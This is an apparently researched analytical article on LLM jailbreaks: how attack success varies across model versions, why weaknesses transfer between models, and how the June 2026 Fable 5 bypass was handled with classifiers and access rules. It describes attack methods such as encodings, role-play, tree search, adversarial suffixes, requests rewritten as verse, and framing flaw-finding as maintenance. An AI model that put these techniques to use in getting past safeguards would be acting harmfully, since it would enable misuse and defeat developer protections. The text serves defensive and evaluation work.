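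A more serious concern is that the attacker also changed. Franco tested Fable 5.1 months after the other models and used a newer model to write the attacks. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success about equally in both attack families. Instead, he says, the gap was huge for persuasion and "exactly zero" for tree search once unanswered attempts were excluded. His table contradicts the zero gap, with tree search rates of 9.74% and 12.07%.

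The argument is also weak because an attacker that writes better might well help persuasion more than tree search. Persuasion gets only one chance, while tree search can correct a poor first prompt. Still, a stronger attacker would not easily explain why tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco says that only the direction of the change is reliable. That seems right, but confirming even the direction would require rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

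It's also unclear which part of the system changed. Franco accessed all the models through the same hosted gateway and saw only the text they returned. He didn't reproduce a finished product's system prompts, output filters and monitoring, which would probably have stopped some of the attacks. An empty response could come from the model or from a filter in front of it, so the drop in empty responses between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 might reflect a looser filter, new weights or both.

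Attack success rates also varied widely by topic. On cybersecurity, attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8 and less than 1.2% of the time against each Fable model. On psychological manipulation, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 45.6% of the time. Fable 5 had the lowest overall rate but was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A company that upgraded from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 could become safer or less safe depending on what its users ask about.

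### Old prompts and old methods

Whether an old attack still works depends partly on whether the attacker reuses its text or only its method. Franco also tested a family of fixed disguises, including encodings, ciphers and role-play, making nearly 47,000 attempts against each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They succeeded 80 times (0.17%) against Opus 4.8 and 17 times (0.04%) against Fable 5. In the *JailbreakRadar* tests, an attack combining encoding with other tricks had worked on 74% of requests against GPT-4 and 78% against DeepSeek-V3. The requests and judges differed, so it is uncertain how far the success rate fell, but fixed disguises rarely work against these two Claude models.

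Tree search also dates from 2023, yet it still succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts against the same line of models. It has lasted longer because it writes new prompts for each target, whereas a developer can train a model to recognise a well-known prompt. Similarly, when Chu and colleagues combined eight external filters, attacks based on existing human-written prompts almost never succeeded, while tree search still worked on 19% of requests.

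Old prompts still aren't safe to ignore, because the protection varies so much between providers, as the results for the September 2025 prompt show.

A new model version can do worse than its predecessor on the same kind of attack test. GPT-3.5 became easier to jailbreak in January 2024, GPT-4 became more vulnerable to at least one method that April, and Fable 5.1 appears to have lost much of Fable 5's resistance to persuasion. A customer who upgrades therefore needs to repeat both the replay test and the fresh search.

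These comparisons give success rates for each version but not a carry-over rate, so they don't show how far the newer models share the older ones' weaknesses. Franco's study would be the easiest to extend, because his software logs every attempt. He could send the prompts behind the 426 successful attacks on Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 unchanged. If most of them worked, Fable 5.1 would have kept its predecessor's weaknesses and added others. If few did, most of its 1,282 failures would be new.

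## Why new models inherit old weaknesses

Tree search, a method from 2023, still finds jailbreaks on 2026 models, even though new versions have new weights and nobody deliberately copies the old weaknesses into them. Attacks built for one company's model also sometimes work on another's, which researchers call transfer.

Researchers have proposed five causes, each of which predicts something that a test could look for.

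| Proposed cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands | Requests in unusual forms succeed, including forms that weaker models can't read |
| Following instructions conflicts with refusing | Prompts succeed by making a refusal break some other instruction |
| Developers use similar data and methods | Separately trained models fail on the same inputs |
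| One model learns from another's outputs | Attacks transfer especially well between those two models |
| Models represent text in similar ways internally | Transfer rises as the representations become more alike |

The causes can act together. For example, a model trained on another's outputs may also come to represent text in a similar way. Most of the evidence concerns transfer between different models rather than between versions of the same model, because outsiders rarely know what a developer reuses when training a new version.

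### Safety training that covers too few kinds of input

A language model first learns from a large, varied collection of text, then learns what to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that a model therefore understands many kinds of input that its refusal training did not cover. They called this "mismatched generalization".

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" reports tests of 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, with the responses labelled by hand. An attack that encoded the request succeeded 34% of the time against GPT-4 but only 3% against the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weaker model was protected because it mostly couldn't read the encoding, not because of its safety training, and about 91% of its responses were unclear.

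A popular role-play prompt showed the opposite pattern, succeeding on 97% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% against GPT-4. GPT-4 was less vulnerable to this prompt but had a new weakness because it could read input that the older model could not.

If this explanation is right, making models larger won't solve the problem and may make it worse, since each new ability gives attackers another form their requests can take. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested the same idea by combining attacks that a model could resist individually, and reported results that support it.

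### Instructions that conflict with refusing

Wei and colleagues' other explanation is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on, learned by maximising roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(z)]$$

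Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, based on human preferences. The KL term measures how far the model $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$, its state before this stage of training. The last term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text $z$ well, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight these two terms.

Only the reward term in the training objective favours refusals. The other terms keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, so the model may comply if a prompt makes a refusal a very unlikely continuation. More data or a larger model wouldn't remove this trade-off, because it is part of the objective.

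To check that the conflict mattered, Wei and colleagues compared two attacks with altered versions. The first attack restricted the wording of the model's response in ways that ruled out the usual refusals. It succeeded on eight of the 32 requests against GPT-4, while a version with the restrictions reversed succeeded on none. The second attack, which dictated how the response should begin, succeeded on seven requests, compared with two when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting.

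These comparisons support the explanation, but the numbers are small and both attacks were much weaker against Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The strongest attack, which exploited both causes, succeeded on 93% of 317 further requests against GPT-4 and 87% against Claude v1.3, but these rates don't show how much each cause contributed.

A model can resist an old type of attack and still have the underlying problem, as Claude v1.3 did. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed. The model even refused a harmless request when it came with one of these prompts. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded.

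Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their explanations only indirectly, because they couldn't examine how either company trained its models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for such failures were "insufficiently understood".

### Shared data, shared methods and other models' outputs

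Both explanations require only that developers train their models in broadly the same way. The Indian Express reported in 2026 that all the leading companies use the same basic techniques to build guardrails, so similar gaps would not be surprising.

Research on image classifiers suggests a more specific reason. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that different models tend to learn similar "non-robust features", which are patterns that help a model classify images but that small changes can disrupt. If two models rely on the same fragile patterns, one altered image can fool both. It is less certain whether this explanation also applies to jailbreaks. Testing it properly would require training several language models from scratch and changing only the data, which would be very expensive.

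*One Leak Away* (2025) studied models that developers had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) from the same base model. The researchers trained a probe to predict, from the base model's internal numbers alone, whether a jailbreak would transfer to a fine-tuned model that the probe had not seen. For models based on Llama 2 7B, the predictions were right about 75% of the time. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves some of the base model's weaknesses in place, so a developer who builds a new version on an old base should expect some of them to return. The predictions don't show what causes the transfer.

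The idea that models pick up weaknesses from each other's outputs goes back to Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They ran an automated search on small open models to find strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, made the models comply. They then tried the same strings on commercial models with 388 requests.

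| Target | Plain request | With strings found on open models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 66.0% |

In the right-hand column, a request counts as a success if any of several strings worked. PaLM 2 also had eight chances to respond each time, so its rate is not directly comparable with the others.

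In Zou and colleagues' experiments, attacks transferred much better to the GPT models as a group than to the Claude models. They suggested that this was because Vicuna, one of the open models used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. That is reasonable, but they didn't test it. Claude Instant 1 was as vulnerable as GPT-4, and PaLM 2 was more vulnerable, at least with its extra chances. Adding a second family of open models to the search raised success against Claude Instant 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% and slightly lowered it against GPT-4, so the choice of source models mattered a lot for some targets.

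Transfer also rose and then fell as the search continued, even though the strings kept getting better at attacking the open models. Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which the search first found something the models had in common and then began to exploit details of the open models.

### Similar internal representations

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) directly tested whether models that represent text in similar ways share weaknesses. The study used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights).

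They first measured how similar the models were, using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, a model computes a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a position in space. The team took these numbers from a point about 80% of the way through each model and found the 100 other prompts closest to each prompt. Two models are similar if they place the same prompts close together. With $G_A$ and $G_B$ as the sets of neighbouring pairs in models A and B, the similarity is

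$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

Suppose we compare only the three nearest neighbours of a question about bread. Model A places it closest to questions about cake, soup and flour, and model B to questions about cake, soup and wine. The models share two of the four distinct neighbours, so their similarity on that prompt is 0.5. The measure uses only harmless prompts, so the models' training to refuse harmful ones should have little direct effect on it.

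The team then applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 inputs, and collected ten responses to each input from every model. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1. An input's "strength" on a model is its average score, while its "success" depends on its highest score. For nearly one input in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a transfer test that collects only one response could easily miss successes.

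Angell and colleagues measured transfer by calculating how well an input's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first model than a randomly chosen input that failed on the second. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A high value doesn't mean that most attacks transfer, because AUROC isn't a success rate.

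No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, although some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Similarity therefore seems to be enough for strength to carry over, but not necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, and three were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Models in one family also tend to share training data and methods, so the correlation doesn't show whether strength carries over because of these or because of similar representations.

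The team therefore tried to make models more similar and see whether transfer increased. They used distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher:

1. They chose three pairs of models from different families.
2. They collected the teacher's responses to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained the student on them.
3. They mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals, so that it would not forget how to refuse. The teacher never received a harmful request during this stage.
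4. They measured similarity again, and tested how well attacks that were strong on the student worked on the teacher.

In the largest pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The two models agreed on about 44 of the 100 nearest neighbours before training and 59 afterwards. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Transfer to the teacher increased in all three pairs at every level of strength the team tested, although the article shows the size of these increases only in charts. Attacks the team developed specifically against the student also transferred better after distillation.

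This is good evidence that learning from another model's harmless outputs can make two models vulnerable to more of the same attacks, but weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason. Distillation also changes how the student writes and which attacks work on it, so the set of "strong" attacks may have been different before and after. Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one point in each model. The experiment covered only three pairs of models and one training setup.

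The 2026 version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona-style attacks transferred far more often than ciphers. Its explanation is that persona attacks exploit what models have in common, while ciphers exploit quirks of one model. A simpler explanation is that many of the models were small and perhaps couldn't read the ciphers, just as GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read encoded requests.

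*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows that attacks don't always transfer, even between models that behave identically. It proves this for two simple networks that give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently inside. Any input that fools one network must also fool the other, but an attacker's change to one network's internal numbers may affect the other differently. The researchers found the same pattern in language models, where attacks on internal representations succeeded on the original model and failed on others.

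Ordinary users can attack a model only through its inputs, and these attacks are more likely to transfer between models than attacks on internal representations. In models that process both images and text, attacks on internal representations could also transfer when the models' representations were similar enough, which partly supports Angell and colleagues' explanation.

### Mapping where models fail

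*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared models by the kinds of prompt that produced bad responses. It arranged prompts on a 25-by-25 grid, with one axis for how indirect the request is and the other for how much authority the user claims. An automated search varied the prompts and kept the prompt that produced the worst response in each cell.

An additional test compared Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. The overlap between two models was the number of cells the search filled for both, divided by the number it filled for at least one. For example, if the search fills 150 cells for each model and 100 of those are the same, it fills 200 different cells in total. The overlap is then 0.5, even though each model shares two-thirds of its cells with the other.

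The overlap ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Two random sets of 150 cells on this grid would have an overlap of about 0.14, so the filled cells clearly weren't random. But a filled cell isn't necessarily a weakness. In the main experiment, the search filled 72% of the grid for GPT-5 mini without finding a single response above the study's failure threshold. The same search method may reach the same parts of the grid whichever model it attacks.

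The study also counts "exploited" cells, which are closer to real weaknesses. The search exploited 193 of the grid's 625 cells on at least one of the five models. It exploited 28 of them on all five models and 64, about a third, on only one, so the counts suggest that the models share only some weaknesses. Munshi and colleagues say that another 296 cells were never exploited, but they don't explain the remaining 136.

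It is also unclear how well the score measures harm. Two judge models assessed each response in ten categories, and no human checked their scores. The score gave equal weight to the judges' yes-or-no votes and their stated confidence. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.47 and never scored above 0.50, which the study describes as consistent refusals. If the judges reported how confident they were in their own verdicts, a response that both were certain was safe would score exactly 0.50. That would explain why GPT-5 mini never exceeded 0.50, and scores just below 0.50 would indicate safety rather than moderate harm.

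If developers passed weaknesses from one version to the next, models from the same company should overlap most. The three Claude models had an average overlap of 0.51 with each other, compared with 0.57 for pairs from different companies. Because of the problems with filled cells, this is only weak evidence against inheritance within a company.

### Requests in verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested whether 25 models from nine providers were more likely to comply with harmful requests rewritten as poems. They used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 requests from a public safety benchmark into verse, and sent each version to every model once.

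| Provider | Plain request | Request in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

Twelve of the 25 models gave a harmful response to more than half the requests in verse. The article says that safety got worse across all the model families. That is true of the provider averages, but Claude Haiku 4.5 improved, responding harmfully to 2.3% of plain requests and 0.6% of those in verse.

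The results fit the idea that safety training covers too few kinds of input, because the requests had the same aim in a different form. But Bisconti and colleagues did not identify the mechanism or which features of poetry matter. They suggest that smaller models may resist better because they understand metaphors less well. That fits OpenAI's GPT-5 family, where the attack success rate rose from 1.5% for the smallest model to 6.1% for the largest, but the smaller of the two Qwen models resisted less well than the larger.

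The exact rates are uncertain. The three open models that judged the responses were also among the models tested, and they could count a response as harmful for going along with a request even if it contained little usable detail. Bisconti and colleagues think their rates are probably too low, but also note that model judges tend to overcount harm. Still, judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 5% to 72%.

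### Which causes have support, and whether developers can avoid them

Training on another model's outputs has the most direct experimental support as an explanation, because Angell and colleagues changed the training and then saw transfer rise. Narrow safety training has support from more models, including recent ones, but outsiders can only infer what the training covered. The evidence for a conflict between instructions and refusals comes mainly from small tests on models from 2023. The evidence for similar representations is a correlation and an experiment that also changed other things. Similar data and methods plausibly play a role, but this is largely untested in language models.

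The differences between providers suggest that developers can avoid much of this inheritance. If similar methods made the same failures inevitable, verse would have worked about equally well on everyone's models. Filters around the models may explain some of the difference, since the tests used each provider's default safety settings. But they can't easily explain why requests in verse succeeded just 8.9% of the time on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, since anyone can download its weights and run them without the company's classifiers. That result indicates that resistance can come from the weights themselves.

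A model that resists one set of poems may still be vulnerable to another. Bisconti and colleagues also wrote 20 poems by hand, based on different requests. These succeeded half the time against gpt-oss-120b and 45% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 9.7% for Claude on the automatically converted requests. The different requests may explain part of the gap, but a developer that tested only the automatic versions would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable both models were to verse.

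## What a patch fixes and what it leaves open

A developer who learns of a jailbreak, such as one of these poems, has to decide what to change and how much the change should cover.

Ordinary software is usually easier to repair than a language model. Suppose a program lets an intruder in whenever someone enters a name longer than 64 characters, because a programmer forgot to check the length. Adding a line of code that checks it blocks every attack that relies on long names, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, and the programmer can confirm this by reading the code. Software patches sometimes miss a case or break something else, but there is normally an identifiable fault to remove.

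A language model's refusals come from billions of weights acting together, so a developer cannot fix a weakness by correcting one faulty line of code. A weakness is a class of inputs without a clear boundary. A patch, meaning any change made to stop a known attack, blocks some inputs in that class, and the developer has to test the model to find out which ones.

### Four places to intervene

| What changes | How fast | What it covers | Cost to ordinary users | How it can regress |
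|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Often months | One template or a whole class, depending on the training | Refusals of harmless requests, sometimes worse performance on other tasks | The next version may lose the improvement |
| System prompt | As fast as someone can edit and test it | Whatever the model treats the new instruction as covering, in one app | Unplanned changes in other responses | A later edit removes or contradicts the instruction |
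| Safety classifier | Days to weeks | One technique or a class, depending on the training examples and threshold | False alarms | The provider loosens the threshold, or a new model needs a new classifier |
| Access rules | Hours | Every attack by the people shut out | Loss of the service | The weakness is exploitable again once access returns |

Of these repairs, only new weights change the model itself, but they can still fix very little. Llama 3.1 refused the old human-written jailbreaks but remained vulnerable to translated requests. Safety training can also make a model worse at other tasks, as it did with Qwen2 7B. A later version may also lose the improvement, as apparently happened with Fable 5.1.

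The system prompt is quick to change but hard to rely on. Even a few sentences unrelated to safety can make some attacks more successful, so a developer who adds an instruction against one attack needs to retest the others. The instruction also protects only one app, and a model's provider can't edit the system prompts of all the businesses that build on the model.

A provider can retrain a classifier without changing the model, so the classifier is the natural place for a quick repair. Access rules, such as bans, lists of approved customers and the complete withdrawal of a model, are even faster, but they leave the weakness unchanged.

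### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic changed both access rules and a classifier in response to a single report. It had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

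Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* adds that executives from other technology companies gave the administration similar warnings.

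On 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the government uses to impose an extra licence requirement on a particular company. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, even inside the United States.

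Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded when his access ended using a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The model last responded just before 9:58 pm. The next message returned an error at 9:59 pm, about four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

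The repair took much longer. Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour the report described. On 26 June, the Commerce Department dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

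Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models in a 30 June letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the specific technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but its announcement doesn't give a false positive rate.

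The missing false-positive rate matters because harmless coding requests far outnumber attacks. Suppose users send a million coding requests a day, of which 100 use the reported technique. A classifier that blocks 99% of the attacks and 0.5% of the harmless requests would block 99 attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests.

### Disagreement about what the bypass exposed

Anthropic maintains that the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws.

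Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the suspension, describes a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws. It doesn't mention exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged only on 30 June.

Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson told Fortune that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it isn't clear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

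The government's explanation focuses on Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

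Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same bypass, but it couldn't establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

In July, however, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of distributing the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done that analysis itself, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

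Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but if it is accurate, the bypass alone is a weak explanation for the suspension, because the centre responsible for technical assessment thought highly even of the safeguards Amazon had bypassed.

Katie Moussouris, a co-author of the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic sent it to her privately. She describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems when asked directly, but helped when they presented the work as ordinary maintenance. The researchers still needed several manual steps to get scripts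 that tested the repairs.

Moussouris argues that developers can't remove this behaviour without making the model worse at defence, because defenders find, repair and test flaws every day. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that existing tools could find the flaws in the Amazon report. But the researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted, so their report can't show whether the same technique would have exposed flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Testing the technique on code with such flaws would be a better check of Anthropic's claim that the bypass exposed no unique capability.

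### The safety margin

Anthropic also argues that the bypass was minor because it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these extra blocked requests the "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and seriously harmful ones score 80 or more. The developer sets the blocking threshold at 50 instead of 80. A request to find a simple flaw in some code scores 60, so the service blocks it even though it is probably harmless.

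An attacker then finds a disguise that lowers scores by 20 points. The request to find a simple flaw now scores 40 and gets through. A seriously harmful request that scored 85 falls only to 65, so the service still blocks it. With the threshold at 80, the same disguise would have let the harmful request through.

A disguise that lowers scores by 40 points would defeat this margin too. Anthropic therefore sorts jailbreaks into three groups: minor ones, which reach only the margin; narrow harmful ones, which unblock a specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones. It classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks.

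Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as part of the margin |
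| Benign | Fixing flaws that someone has already identified | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

The second and third categories are hard to tell apart in the Amazon case. A request to repair code may look the same whether the flaw is simple or extremely hard to find. A classifier that also checks the response can identify which flaw the model found, but it would still have to estimate whether other models could have found it, and the answer changes as those models improve. A wide margin avoids this judgement by blocking many requests of both kinds, which is why it affects so many legitimate users.

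Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the new classifier leaves defenders with a weaker model for everyday work, while attackers can use other models. She adds that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic can shrink the margin again, as it has for biology. In August 2026, it spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and then retrained it. In testing, the service passed about 85% fewer biology requests to another model, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. Anthropic also tested whether the classifier still recognised harmful content, and it kept restrictions on subjects such as virology and toxicology.

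Anthropic reports about 55% fewer blocks for a later model, Fable 5.2, than for Fable 5.1 (Le Goff, *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*).

Fewer blocks could mean that a classifier has become better at recognising harmless requests, or that it simply lets more through. To find out whether an adjustment has reopened an old weakness, a developer has to replay the attacks the classifier used to stop, including the one in the Amazon report.

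### Trying again against a 99% block rate

At first sight, a 99% block rate seems to offer little protection against a persistent attacker. If each try has a 1% chance of getting through, the formula for independent tries gives

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

That is a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, assuming the tries are independent. This assumption is usually wrong when an attacker sends the same text to the same classifier.

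Unlike the main model's responses, a classifier's score doesn't depend on random sampling. The same classifier should give the same text the same score, apart from tiny numerical differences that matter only near the threshold.

Suppose 99 of 100 possible wordings of an attack score above the threshold and are blocked, and one scores below it. An attacker who picks a wording at random has a 1% chance of choosing the one that gets through. If the chosen wording is blocked, it will also be blocked the next 99 times the attacker sends it.

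| Number of tries | Chance of getting through with one wording repeated | Chance with an independent new wording each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |

Real attacks fall between these two columns. Attackers can reword a blocked request, but the new wordings will resemble each other, and a classifier that recognises the general technique may block nearly all of them. A classifier that checks the response can also give different results for the same request, because the model's response varies between samples.

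The right calculation depends on what Anthropic counted as a "case", which it didn't specify in its announcement. If the team sent one wording 1,000 times and fewer than ten attempts got through, the formula would be roughly right for that wording. If it tested 1,000 different wordings once each, the 1% is the share of wordings that got through, and some of those may get through every time.

A prompt that gets past the classifier may still not produce a harmful result, because the model can refuse. Anthropic says the model provides information in a small share of cases, and that this information isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. An attacker who tries repeatedly also gives the company more chances to notice. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

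Because the classifier's verdicts are consistent, a wording that gets past it for one user will get past it for every user until the developer blocks it for all of them at once.

### How far a repair generalises from a few examples

The Fable 5 repair started from one report. Whether one report is enough depends on how well a classifier trained on a few examples recognises attacks that differ from them.

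*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind quickly, instead of relying on a model that nobody can jailbreak. The researchers used a language model to write many variations of each jailbreak they had observed, which they called "proliferation". They then compared five defences that used these variations.

The best defence was an input classifier trained on the variations. With only one example of each attack strategy, it reduced attack success by a factor of more than 240 for the kinds of attack it had seen and more than 15 for other kinds. An attack that originally worked 48% of the time would then work less than 0.2% of the time if the classifier had seen its kind, and less than 3.2% if it had not.

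These results show that a defender doesn't need thousands of real attacks to block a known technique. They also show that protection can weaken considerably as attacks become less like the examples, even in a test the defenders designed.

Later studies have found a similar gap between familiar attacks and attacks that adapt. Chu and colleagues tested combined filters, and Franco tested Fable 5. In both studies, familiar attacks almost never worked, but tree search sometimes did. Neither study compared a system before and after a patch, so they don't measure how well a particular patch generalised.

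Anthropic's 99% figure covers only the familiar end of this range. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the repair as a single filter tuned to block one technique. The filter may also block related techniques, but the figure doesn't measure how many.

A fuller test would use three sets of attacks that the developer had kept out of the classifier's training:

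1. The reported technique, applied to different code.
2. The same technique in substantially different words.
3. Other techniques for getting the same information.

High block rates on only the first set would suggest that the developer had fixed one template. If the rates stayed high on all three sets, the fix would cover something closer to a class of attacks. The developer would also need to measure false alarms on ordinary coding work each time, since a classifier can block every attack by blocking everything. Some researchers also retrain their detectors on a regular schedule instead of waiting for a crisis.

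### Copies that a patch does not reach

A successful repair protects only the copies of a model that receive it.

| Copy | New weights | New classifier | New access rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older snapshot from the same provider | Don't affect it | Protects it if the provider applies the classifier there | Can restrict or withdraw it |
| Same model on another company's cloud | Arrive when the host offers the new version | Protects it only if the host's service uses the classifier | Must take effect at the host too |
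| Downloaded open weights | Help only if the owner switches versions | Helps only if the owner installs it | Can't withdraw the copy |

Older snapshots remain on sale because customers have built products around them and don't want the behaviour to change. Opus 4.8, for example, stayed in use for at least five months. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, the error message Willison received directed him to Opus 4.8. In November, after Anthropic had released both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the service still sent cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 when it blocked them on Fable 5.2.

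In Franco's tests, Opus 4.8 was much easier to jailbreak on cybersecurity than Fable 5. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 responds instead, so the user reaches a model that is easier to jailbreak but can do less damage. This fallback is reasonable only if Opus 4.8 lacks the abilities that make Fable 5 dangerous. Because of it, testers also have to record which model responded.

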